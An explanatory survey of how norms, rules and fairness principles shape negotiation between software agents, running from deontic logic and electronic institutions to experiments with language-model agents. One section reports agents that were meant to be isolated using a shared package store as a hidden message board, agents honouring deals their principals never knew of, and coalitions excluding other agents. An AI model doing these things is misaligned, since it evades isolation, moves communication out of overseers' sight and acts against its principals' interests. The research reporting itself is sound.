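Tennenholtz argues that caution suits a firm that has promised its clients a certain number of completed tasks. Caution does not suit every goal-directed agent, however. If the picker works in the north aisle four times out of five, a sweeper that maximises the average number of jobs it finishes will break the law by cutting across, because it then averages 2.4 jobs, compared with 1.8 if it works in the north aisle.

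Zlotkin and Rosenschein also rely on some obedience from their agents. The agents may toss a coin to choose between two plans, and must then carry out the chosen plan even if one of them would do better by refusing. The designer therefore has to enforce or build in a norm of keeping agreements. A norm-following agent may keep its agreements without the threat of a penalty, but the firm that deploys it can still replace it with an agent that breaks them.

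### Obligations, permissions and prohibitions

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that agents always obey, but researchers on *normative multi-agent systems* often want agents that can recognise a norm and decide whether to follow it. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, call this *normative choice*. They point out that breaches can be useful because they can lead a group to a better norm.

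To make such a choice, an agent needs a representation of the norm. Designers commonly use *deontic logic*, a formal system for reasoning about what agents must, may and must not do. If O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, then *p* is prohibited when O(not *p*) holds and permitted otherwise. Designers can attach these norms to roles and state when each applies.

| Role | Norm | Condition |
|---|---|---|
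| Seller's agent | must mention a defect | it knows of one |
| Seller's agent | must not sell to anyone else | it has accepted an offer |
| Buyer's agent | may keep its principal's limit private | always |
| Buyer's agent | must pay | it has received the bicycle |

The permission in the table protects the buyer's agent from market sanctions if a seller complains that the agent would not reveal its principal's limit.

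### Electronic institutions

Designers can also make some breaches impossible. In the 1990s Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and colleagues in Barcelona developed *electronic institutions*, modelled on the fish auction in the Spanish port of Blanes. An electronic institution divides an activity into scenes, such as registering goods, bidding and settling accounts. An agent's role determines which scenes it can enter and which messages it can send in each. Software between the agents blocks all other messages.

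In the Blanes auction, the price of a box of fish falls until a buyer claims it.

| Role | Moves open during bidding |
|---|---|
| Auctioneer | announce a box, call the next lower price, declare it sold |
| Buyer | claim the box at the current price, or stay silent |
| Seller | none |

This partly answers Zlotkin and Rosenschein, because the designer needs to control only the channel the agents use to bargain. Whatever its programmer intended, a buyer cannot invent a rival offer or claim it can't afford the price, because no permitted message expresses either.

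Within the role, each buyer still decides when to claim the box. Suppose the price starts at 100 and falls in steps of 5, and a buyer's principal will pay up to 70. A goal-directed agent estimates whether anyone else will claim the box at 70, and waits for 65 if it thinks the risk of losing the box is worth taking. A norm-following agent might claim it at the price that similar boxes fetched last week. The institution allows both approaches, and it can't prevent two buyers from agreeing outside the auction to take turns staying silent.

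### Conflicts inside one agent

A role can give an agent obligations that conflict with each other or with its other aims. Standard deontic logic cannot represent conflicting obligations, because it treats "*p* is obligatory" and "*not p* is obligatory" as a contradiction. An agent that reasons in this logic can derive any conclusion from such a pair.

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, designed an agent that expects such conflicts. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Obligations come from outside the agent, desires from inside, and intentions from its earlier decisions. Each of these four components contains rules of the form "if this, then that", and every rule has a rank. The agent reaches a decision in steps:

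1. It starts with a set of statements containing what it has observed.
2. It finds the rules whose conditions are in the set and whose conclusions do not contradict anything there.
3. It applies the highest-ranked of these rules and adds the conclusion to the set.
4. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new, then passes the result to a planner.

An agent's type depends on the order of its components. There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that put beliefs first. In any other order, the agent could believe something because it wanted it to be true, or keep intending to do something it knew was impossible.

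Suppose a bicycle shop's agent has one delivery slot on Saturday. It is obliged to deliver to the first customer who paid, it intended last week to use the slot to collect stock, and it desires the extra money another customer has offered for quick delivery.

| Order | Type of agent | Use of the slot |
|---|---|---|
| B, I, O, D | stable and social | collect stock |
| B, I, D, O | stable and selfish | collect stock |
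| B, O, I, D | social | deliver to the first customer |
| B, O, D, I | social | deliver to the first customer |
| B, D, I, O | selfish | deliver to the customer paying extra |
| B, D, O, I | selfish | deliver to the customer paying extra |

An agent is *social* if its obligations override its desires and *selfish* if its desires override its obligations. In a *stable* agent, earlier intentions override both. If the shop had no plan to collect stock, the two stable agents would act differently, and the social one would deliver to the first customer. If the van broke down, the belief that no delivery was possible would override everything else.

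A selfish BOID agent still meets any obligation that does not conflict with its desires. A social one gives up even its strongest desire for the slightest conflicting obligation, because the order of the components does not depend on how much is at stake. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, point out that the order can also be partial, with no general priority between desires and obligations. The designer then has to resolve the remaining conflicts in some other way.

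Resolving conflicts one at a time can also go wrong. Broersen and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris but can't do both, and must tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's. This duty arises only once Al decides not to do Bob's task, but it should affect that decision. Bob's task may be trivial, while failing to tell him could give Al a reputation for being unreliable. The full version of BOID therefore works out the consequences of each choice before selecting one.

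### Confidentiality against candour

A student looking for a bicycle has told her agent in confidence that she can pay up to 80 and needs it by Friday. The agent has two obligations:

- Confidentiality: do not reveal what the principal has said in confidence.
- Candour: answer the other side's questions about the sale truthfully.

The seller's agent asks for the most the buyer would pay. Making the buyer's agent social doesn't determine how it should respond, because candour and confidentiality are both obligations. Its designer can resolve the conflict by *priority*, ranking one rule above the other. If candour ranks higher, the agent reveals the buyer's limit of 80, and the seller's agent will probably hold out for that price. If confidentiality ranks higher, the agent keeps the limit to itself.

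But candour combines a duty to answer with a duty not to lie. If confidentiality overrides the whole rule, the agent may falsely claim that the student can pay only 50. Ranking the two duties separately avoids this. The agent can then say that it does not discuss its principal's limit, which breaks the duty to answer but is not a lie. It should give this reply whatever the limit is, because refusing only when the limit is high would reveal that it is high.

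*Specificity* can resolve the conflict without a ranking. Suppose the market's rules require agents to answer questions about the sale, but also require buyers' agents to keep their principals' limits private. Questions about limits are a subset of questions about the sale, so the privacy rule is narrower and is treated as an exception to the broader rule. Lawyers use the same principle when a specific statute conflicts with a general one.

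Next the seller's agent asks when the student needs the bicycle. Specificity does not help the student's agent here, because neither of its obligations is an exception to the other. Some confidences have nothing to do with the sale, and many questions about the sale do not involve a confidence. If confidentiality always took priority, the agent would again refuse to answer, even though the student might lose the bicycle if nobody arranges for her to collect it in time.

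The agent can instead use *argumentation*, building arguments for and against answering and comparing them. *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, by Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, distinguishes two ways to attack an argument. An agent can *rebut* it by arguing for the opposite conclusion, or *undercut* it by attacking a step that leads to the conclusion.

The student's agent has a reason to answer, because the seller's agent has asked a question about the sale, and a reason not to, because the student mentioned Friday in confidence. These two arguments rebut each other. But the student also told her agent to arrange collection by Friday, which it can't do without mentioning the day, so she can't have meant to keep the date secret from the seller. This undercuts the argument against answering. Nothing undercuts the argument for answering, so it is the stronger one under Parsons and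 colleagues' ranking. The agent says that the student would like to collect the bicycle by Friday, but not that she has no other way to get to lectures.

A designer who ranks duties by priority has to foresee which duty should take precedence. An agent that uses argumentation can consider details like the student's instruction, but it has to recognise that they matter. It can also abandon a duty if it accepts a bad argument.

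### Arguments that change what the other side wants

In *argumentation-based negotiation*, agents also give reasons for their offers and refusals. Sierra, Jennings and colleagues (1997) write in *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation* that giving reasons can persuade because it changes the mental state of the agents involved.

In Parsons and colleagues' example, one agent wants to hang a picture and has a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, but needs a nail. Another agent has a nail and wants to hang a mirror. The first agent asks for the nail, but the second refuses because it needs the nail for its mirror. The first replies that a mirror can be hung with a screw and a screwdriver, and offers its own. The second agent then hands over the nail.

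The second agent has a planning rule that if it knows only one way to achieve something, it must intend to have whatever that way requires. It knew only how to hang a mirror with a nail, so it intended to keep the nail. Once it learns of another way, the rule no longer applies, and it no longer has that reason to refuse. If the first agent had just offered to swap the screw and screwdriver for the nail, the second would have refused because it had no use for them.

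Sharing reasons can also lead to a deal on the bicycle when no price would work. Suppose the seller will accept no less than 60 and a buyer can pay no more than 45. The buyer's agent asks why the seller needs 60. The seller's agent answers that the money is for a bicycle for the seller's daughter, and the buyer's agent replies that the buyer's son has just outgrown his. They agree to trade the seller's bicycle for the son's old one plus 20.

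An economist could reply that neither example changes anyone's basic preferences. The second agent always wanted its mirror on the wall, and the seller always wanted a bicycle for his daughter. Arguing revealed new ways to get these things, but two fully informed maximisers would have found the same deals without arguing. Arguing overcomes a fixed preference for a means, such as keeping the nail or getting at least 60.

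An argument can change which price a norm-following agent thinks is right, not just how it tries to get that price. For example, the seller's agent sees itself as a dealer in collectors' pieces and holds out for 75. Suppose the buyer's agent points out that the advertisement appeared on a student exchange, where the custom is to ask half the price of a new bicycle, or 60. If the seller's agent accepts that this custom applies, it will ask for 60 because it no longer regards 75 as the right price.

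Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004) report in *Argumentation-based negotiation* that researchers consider exchanging arguments essential in some cases where agents do not meet the usual assumptions about rationality. Refusals are also more useful when agents give reasons for them. Van Veenen and Prakken observe in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation* that the other agent can take the reason into account in its next offer, or dispute it if it is mistaken.

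In experiments with simulated societies of agents, Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009) found that arguing helped agents with imperfect knowledge, and that arguing early in a negotiation was more efficient than arguing late. The benefit shrank as resources became more plentiful, since an agent that can easily find a resource elsewhere has less need to persuade another agent to give it up.

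Parsons and colleagues' agents are unusually easy to persuade because they believe whatever another agent tells them and, when asked, give away anything they do not intend to use. An agent could therefore have obtained the nail in the same way by lying about the screw.

### Language models that look for an authority

In all these systems, a programmer has to write the norms in a form the agents can process. A language-model agent can read norms written in ordinary English, but may not know which of several sources to follow. For example, a marketplace's help page might recommend selling a used bicycle at half the price of a new one, while a popular forum recommends two-thirds. A newcomer needs to know which recommendation the other traders follow.

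In 2024 Atrisha Sarkar, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a *normative module*, a part of a language-model agent that learns from interactions with others which of several institutions the group treats as authoritative. In the bicycle market, an agent might notice that traders criticise sellers who ignore the help page but never those who ignore the forum. It could then predict which prices other traders will penalise and tell which breaches it should penalise itself. In the team's tests, agents with the module cooperated more stably than agents without it.

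### Coding agents that make their own rules

Agents may also develop rules that nobody gave them. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents were meant to work in isolation but used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They invented conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" for managing shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

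In a controlled experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave five coding agents separate programming tasks but only one computer to run programs on. Each agent had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, so it could make little progress without computer time. In the basic set-up, each agent had 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits to bid with.

In each round, the agents declared which place in the queue they wanted, for how long, and what they would pay. They then gave their reasons, exchanged private messages if they wished, and voted on the order. Their instructions made bids the main basis for the order but gave no other rule.

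Agents often appealed to familiar scheduling rules, such as *shortest job first* and *earliest deadline first*. Such rules can determine who goes first when, for example, three agents need the computer at the same time.

| Agent | Time needed | Deadline | Finishes under shortest job first | Finishes under earliest deadline first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 seconds | 70 seconds | 120 seconds | 60 seconds |
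| B | 20 seconds | 200 seconds | 20 seconds | 120 seconds |
| C | 40 seconds | 130 seconds | 60 seconds | 100 seconds |

Shortest job first gives an average wait of 27 seconds, but A misses its deadline. Earliest deadline first lets everyone finish in time and raises the average wait to 53 seconds. Both rules are sensible, but A and B would prefer different ones.

Three language models classified the behaviour in each round. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which groups running on each model showed each of four kinds of behaviour. A round could count towards more than one kind.

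| Model | Shortest job first | Earliest deadline first | Trading favours | Making rules for later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 44 | 3 | 19 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 30 | 13 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50 | 32 | 21 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues use "institution" only for rules and commitments that agents devise themselves and that last beyond the round in which they arise, so they exclude the two scheduling rules. Shortest job first, for example, appears in operating systems textbooks, and agents may apply it each time without regard to what the group did before.

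The agents devised some lasting rules. In one case, an agent proposed breaking ties in order of task number, and another later cited this as the group's established rule. Reverse order would have worked just as well, so the rule is close to a convention in Lewis's sense. Agents also promised favours and kept their promises even when this meant giving up a better place. One explained that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it means losing something.

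An agent that keeps a promise against its immediate interest may be following a norm, or it may be pursuing a goal and expecting to need favours later. One agent said it was accepting a later slot to "bank the goodwill" for a time when an early slot would matter more. When Kumar and colleagues removed GLM-5.3 agents' memory of earlier rounds, the share of rounds with traded favours fell from 18% to zero. This fits both explanations, since an agent that can't remember earlier rounds can't follow a precedent set in them or ask for a favour to be returned.

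Some alliances also broke down into bidding wars late in a run. This is expected of agents that cooperate only while they have something left to gain, but Kumar and colleagues suggest that the set-up may have contributed. After each task, the agents wrote a report that encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not led to a finished program.

The agents' rules did not always serve their principals. Some agents gave up a better slot to honour a deal their principals knew nothing about, and a few coalitions of agents kept others away from the computer. The agents also had instructions to keep their remaining time private, so an agent that asked for priority because of its deadline faced much the same conflict as the student's agent. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agents' rules led to more finished work than a central scheduler would have.

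As in the fish auction, the designers had fixed which moves each agent could make. But these agents could also send private messages and remember earlier rounds, so they could add their own rules to the auction. Models that traded more favours also tended to use the private channel more. To let bids alone decide the order, a designer would therefore have to restrict what agents can say to each other, which would remove the useful arguments along with the private deals.

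## When agents follow different norms

Two coding agents can both be trying to be fair and still want different queues if one wants the shortest job first and the other wants the earliest deadline first. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, a clash between parties that follow different but defensible principles for choosing among deals.

### One game with several fair answers

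Their main example is an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky. Both players choose B or S, and they get nothing unless they match.

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Row, who chooses the row, does better if both players play B, while Column does better if both play S. A *welfare function* scores outcomes by how good they are for the players jointly. In the even version of the game, every welfare function that treats the players alike gives the highest score to tossing a coin that both can see, but in this version these functions differ on which option scores highest.

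| Principle | Score | B | S | Coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | sum of payoffs | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| Egalitarian | lower payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | S |
| Nash | product of payoffs | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | coin toss |

The coin toss gives Row 3 on average and Column 1.5. No other lottery has a higher product. If the players match on B with probability *p* and on S otherwise, the product is

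(2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*²,

which is highest when *p* is one half. A principle from the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky also leads to the coin toss. It gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could hope for, and here Row gets three-quarters of 4 and Column three-quarters of 2.

Players' interests can conflict without any normative disagreement. If the two good outcomes had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), Column would prefer the second, but it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less. No *impartial* principle, meaning one whose score stays the same when the players swap places, would rank it higher.

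If Row is utilitarian and Column is egalitarian, Row plays B, Column plays S, and both get nothing in every round. They would also get nothing if they exchanged principles, even though each would then be giving up its own favourite outcome. An egalitarian Row plays S, which would give it 2 instead of 4, and a utilitarian Column plays B, which would give it 1 instead of 2. *How Norms Can Generate Conflict* (Winter, Rauhut and Helbing, 2012) models the same problem among people, whose transactions can fail even though their motives are cooperative.

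### When another norm looks like cheating

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of policies that comply with it, a test for whether someone has deviated, and a policy for punishing deviations. One norm for the repeated game is that both players always play B, and a player who sees a deviation keeps playing B. This punishes a deviation by Column because Column gets 0 instead of 1 when it plays S. A similar norm has both players always play S. If Row follows the B norm and Column follows the S norm, each detects a deviation in every round and responds by repeating its own action.

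The test compares behaviour with only one norm, so a partner who follows a different norm can fail it just as a cheat would. This happened in a game where a red and a blue agent collected coins on a grid. They could pick up a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefited one of them more. Each could also pick up a "disagreement" coin of its own colour alone. Always going for the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward, but under a principle that also penalises inequality, the agent who gains less may sometimes take a disagreement coin. Some agents treated this as cheating and switched to a policy designed to minimise the other's reward.

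In the game with B and S, agents using the same learning method did not mistake a different principle for cheating, since nobody can gain from a mismatch. But they also had no way to respond to the disagreement, so they kept mismatching.

People seem to make similar mistakes. In *Normative conflict and feuds* (Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, 2012), participants contributed to a common good that benefited some more than others, so several rules about who should pay were plausible. Punishment was then much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud. A person who has followed a reasonable rule may see punishment as an attack.

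### Agents that can switch norms

The 2021 experiments by Stastny and colleagues used small agents that learned these games from scratch and had no language. In most of the experiments, an agent learned one policy to maximise a given welfare function and another to punish cheats. The welfare function was either the total payoff or the total minus a penalty for inequality. If the penalty is *β* times the gap between the payoffs, one round of B scores 5 − 3*β* and one of S scores 4, so the inequality-averse function favours S when *β* is more than a third.

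Agents trained separately usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation. In the B and S game and the coin game, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

Stastny and colleagues therefore designed a *norm-adaptive policy*, which can switch between norms depending on what the other party does. Its designer gives it a set of acceptable principles, and it proceeds as follows:

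1. It picks a principle from the set, at random or in order of preference.
2. It plays the cooperative policy for that principle.
3. If the other agent seems to be following a different principle, it picks again from its own set and does not punish.
4. If the other agent is cheating, it punishes.

Suppose that Row and Column both accept the utilitarian and egalitarian principles, and that each picks again at random after every mismatch. They match half the time, so on average they lose one round before they settle. They are equally likely to settle on B or S, which gives them the same average payoffs as the coin toss. If Column accepts only the egalitarian principle, they still lose one round on average, but they always settle on S. In the experiments with this game, the agents failed to coordinate only when they had no accepted principle in common.

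The result in the coin game was less clear-cut. In the table, 1 means the best possible outcome under one of the two principles, and 0 means cooperation broke down.

| First agent accepts \ Second agent accepts | Total only | Inequality-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

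Whether two norms clash can depend on which agent holds which. Agents with no principle in common scored 0.12 with the norms assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped, probably because the cooperation coin favours one of the agents. A favoured agent that would let its partner take extra coins loses nothing if the partner never takes any. With the norms swapped, the partner takes extra coins and the favoured agent punishes it.

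Language-model agents have shown a similar asymmetry. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), agents representing automated and human-driven vehicles bargained over road space. When only one side had a fairness-oriented objective, the rate of agreement differed by 29 percentage points depending on which side had it. The difference fell to 16 points when the agents lacked background knowledge about traffic.

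### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's norm. If Row accepts both principles and Column accepts only the egalitarian one, they settle on S, and Row gets 2 instead of the 4 it might have had. Row still does better than getting nothing, but Column has gained by refusing to consider anything else, and an agent with no principles could use the same tactic.

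Suppose each principal decides in advance how flexible its agent will be. The average payoffs, excluding the rounds the agents lose before they match, are as follows.

| | Column accepts both | Column accepts only egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row accepts only utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal prefers a rigid agent if the other principal's agent is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. The stable combinations give payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), as in the original game, so the principals face the same bargaining problem when they design their agents.

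Stastny and colleagues argue that better design cannot remove this trade-off. If a utilitarian Row meets an egalitarian Column and both norms are equilibria, Row cannot get more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by abandoning the egalitarian norm when both players follow it. For the same reason, Column cannot get more than 1. Their payoffs are therefore at most (2, 1), and matching on either letter would leave one of them better off and the other no worse off. An agent that reaches good outcomes with many kinds of partners has to give way to some of them, and a partner who knows this can take advantage. This limit applies even if the agents can talk first.

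### A norm for choosing norms

Row and Column could also share a rule for what to do when their principles conflict, such as tossing a coin between the outcomes those principles lead to. Stastny and colleagues call this a *higher-order norm*, a norm whose compliant policies are themselves norm-adaptive. Sharing one could make flexibility safer, because an agent that refused to toss the coin would be breaking the norm, and the other could punish it.

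But Row and Column may want different higher-order norms. Column might accept the coin while Row insists that the higher total should always decide. They would then need a norm for choosing among higher-order norms, and they could disagree about that too.

Economists have tried to stop this regress with *meta-bargaining*, in which each party proposes a principle and a fixed procedure combines the proposals. In van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), each party demands what its principle would give it. The procedure then removes every deal that gives a party more than it demanded, applies the principles to the deals that remain, and repeats. Van Damme proved that only Nash's solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining game, so parties who want to do well would have reason to propose it.

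This proof does not settle the dispute between Row and Column, because it covers only principles that give the same result when one party's utilities are rescaled. That excludes both the utilitarian and the egalitarian principles. The procedure could not separate these two anyway. Row would demand 4 and Column 2, and no deal gives either of them more than that, so it would not rule out any deals. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, found a different game that admits every principle and any number of parties, and it again supports Nash's principle.

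The parties still have to agree on the procedure, and economists have not settled on one. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's procedure can end in a deal that is not Pareto-optimal, and proposed a modified version. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a rival procedure by Chun and finds undesirable properties in both.

The regress matters less in practice than in theory, because the agents need to share a rule at only one level, and they can share it by convention without justifying it. General rules may also be easier to agree on than individual deals. A firm whose agents are in Row's position half the time and Column's the other half averages 2.5 a round if everyone plays B, 2.25 if they use the coin, and 2 if everyone plays S. Two such firms would both choose B, though a firm whose agents are always in Column's position would not.

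### How people handle the same choice

In *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) gave pairs of people two minutes to choose between an equal contract and an unequal one with a higher total payoff. They could chat and make as many proposals as they liked, but they earned nothing from that round if they did not agree. Each row of the table describes the choices of 56 pairs.

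| Equal contract | Unequal contract | Chose equal | Chose unequal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70 | 40, 120 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 60, 60 | 40, 120 | 64% | 30% | 5% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 120 | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| 50, 50 | 40, 240 | 30% | 61% | 9% |

These choices are much like the one between S and B, but nearly every pair made a deal. No principle in the earlier table explains which contract they chose. Maximising the sum of payoffs always selects the unequal contract, and maximising the lower payoff always selects the equal one. Maximising the product selects the unequal contract in every row but the top one, yet most pairs chose 60 each over 40 and 120. People seem to have weighed what one person would gain against what the other would give up.

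Pairs rarely left the choice to chance. A quarter of them played rock-paper-scissors over the chat when two mirror-image unequal contracts were available, such as (40, 120) and (120, 40), but only about 2% did when there was just one unequal contract. In the game with 60 each, 30% of pairs reached a standoff between the two contracts, and none settled it this way. Many people evidently share a higher-order norm of randomising between mirror-image contracts, but they rarely apply it when equality conflicts with a higher total, as it does in the choice between S and B.

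The other contracts on offer also affected which one pairs chose. When both unequal contracts were available, 46% of pairs chose 50 each, compared with 32% when the only unequal contract was (40, 120). The equal contract may have looked like a compromise between the two extremes. Across all the games, this effect was strong enough to violate Nash's condition that removing unchosen deals should not change the outcome.

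Agents that follow different norms can probably coordinate better if they talk. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues in which two players received four cards each, and the four aces were worth £10 together and nothing apart. Each player then demanded a share, and both got nothing if their demands totalled more than £10. Players could divide the money equally or in proportion to the aces they held. Among those with three aces, 52% demanded £5, 24% demanded £6 and 12% demanded £7.50. Among those with one ace, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50. If players with three aces were randomly paired with players with one, at least 17% of pairs would demand too much, because the player with one ace would ask for £5 while the other asked for £6 or £7.50.

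### Agents without a welfare function

Stastny and colleagues' norm-adaptive agents still maximise a fair measure of everyone's payoffs, but a norm-following agent that only tries to act as a decent seller would has no such measure to maximise.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they have no principle of fairness. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents to increase their own reward while anticipating how their partner would learn. Pairs that trained together in the B and S game coordinated well, but different pairs settled on different outcomes. Their conventions were incompatible, so agents from different pairs often failed to match.

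The formal definition of a norm doesn't involve welfare either, so it also applies to the bicycle sale. Suppose the buyer's agent prices the bicycle at what the seller originally paid, less wear, which gives 50, while the seller's agent uses the price of similar bicycles, which is 65. If neither accepts another way of setting the price, there is no sale, although both principals would gain at either price. If both also accept the custom of asking half the price of a new bicycle, they can trade at 60. Again, the outcome depends on whether the sets of acceptable norms overlap.

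Recognising the other side's norm is harder without a welfare function. The norm-adaptive algorithm can work out what each principle recommends because it has a short list of principles and both players' rewards. An agent selling a bicycle doesn't have a full list of the customs the buyer might follow, or know how much the buyer values the bicycle. Unlike the learning agents, it has language and can ask, but the buyer's agent can claim to follow whichever custom gives the lowest price.

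Agents may also share a norm that serves them badly. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language-model agents divided resources between projects with different needs. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a resource, and in nearly half of those rounds an unequal split could have produced a better outcome. Because both agents accepted equal division, they could settle without finding out what each project required.

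### Contracts that agents negotiate for themselves

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on uneven bargaining problems in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a benchmark called CT-Bench. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares. To move onto a square, a player gives up a chip of that square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the goal. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and otherwise scores nothing.

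On half of the 80 boards, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs Red's help. In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's moves and can break those promises. Each of six models played against copies of itself. The best known was GPT-4.1, so the results describe models well behind the best of late 2026. Each agent's prompt described it as selfish and caring only about its own score.

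Without contracts, no model produced a game on these uneven boards in which both players did better than they would have alone. When players could swap chips directly, which removes the risk of a broken promise, both did better in 20% of games.

An equal exchange can fail to benefit both agents. Suppose Red can reach the goal alone in six moves, for a score of 70, while Blue lacks one red chip and would score 0. If each pays for one of the other's moves, both score 70, so Red gains nothing. If Blue pays for two of Red's moves and Red pays for one of Blue's, Red scores 75 and Blue 65.

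Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before play. A *tile contract* listed the squares on which one player would pay for the other, and software enforced it. A *natural-language contract* was the conversation, and another model read it at each move to determine who had to pay. A *points contract* transferred up to 20 points from a player who reached the goal. The table gives averages for the six models.

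| Contract | Joint score, share of maximum | Both reach the goal | Both beat playing alone (uneven boards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |
| Tile | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Natural language | 75% | 57% | 9% |

Tile contracts helped most overall, but on the uneven boards the benefit went to the weaker player, Blue, whose average score rose by 68%. Red's average score did not change significantly. In 49% of the tile contracts on these boards, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models did not find better terms for Red and defaulted to balanced ones. The same result could also come from a habit of equal exchange that persisted despite the instruction to be selfish.

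The same models behaved differently with points contracts. On 39% of uneven boards, the contract had only one player give points to the other. Red gained an average of 7.4 points from these contracts when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Agents may lean towards equal numbers when they count squares, but pay more attention to which player needs the other when they negotiate over points. If so, whoever designs the form of a contract also influences which norm the agents apply.

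Natural-language contracts sometimes made matters worse. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with a contract and 61% without one. The contracts usually covered only some of the moves the players needed, but agents turned down further trades, saying they already had an agreement.

The agents accepted 86% of contracts, including many that left one side no better off. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found a similar gap between reaching a deal and reaching a good one in 160 simulated buying and selling tasks. Claude's deals achieved almost all the available gains in 21% of tasks and GPT-5.4's did so in 15%, but only about 8% of each model's deals were also close to an even split.

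Games between copies of the same model don't show how separately trained agents treat each other, so Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on boards where each player needed the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to GPT-4.1. The smaller Qwen model kept 6 of 102 when it moved first and none of 31 when it moved second, and GPT-4.1 scored almost nothing against it. With tile contracts, GPT-4.1's average score in these games rose to about 50. Enforcing the contracts made up for the broken promises, but the models still had to agree on who would pay for which squares.

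## How language-model agents negotiate

The agents in CT-Bench traded chips for points. In Project Deal, agents haggled in ordinary language over their principals' belongings, so their bargaining habits affected what real people paid.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic ran the market in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. It recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget. After an interview of less than ten minutes, each employee's agent traded on Slack, a workplace messaging platform, and could not consult the employee before closing a deal.

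Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants did not know which market was real, or how the four differed, until after they took a survey.

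One deal was for a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs. The buyer's agent had told the whole market it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75. The buyer's agent proposed to "meet in the middle" at $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

The first of these middles, $55, is halfway between $75 and $35, but nobody had offered $35. The seller's agent did not object, and it lowered its price by $10 after a single counteroffer from a buyer that had said it could pay $100. A goal-directed seller would probably have held out a little longer. These two agents settled the price by custom, much as the decent seller would.

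When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer in another market, it got only $38. Across 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

The principals hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated each deal's fairness on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint of 4 meant that both sides had been treated fairly and each end meant that one of them had not. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This may be because a price halfway between two offers can look fair even when one of the offers was far too low.

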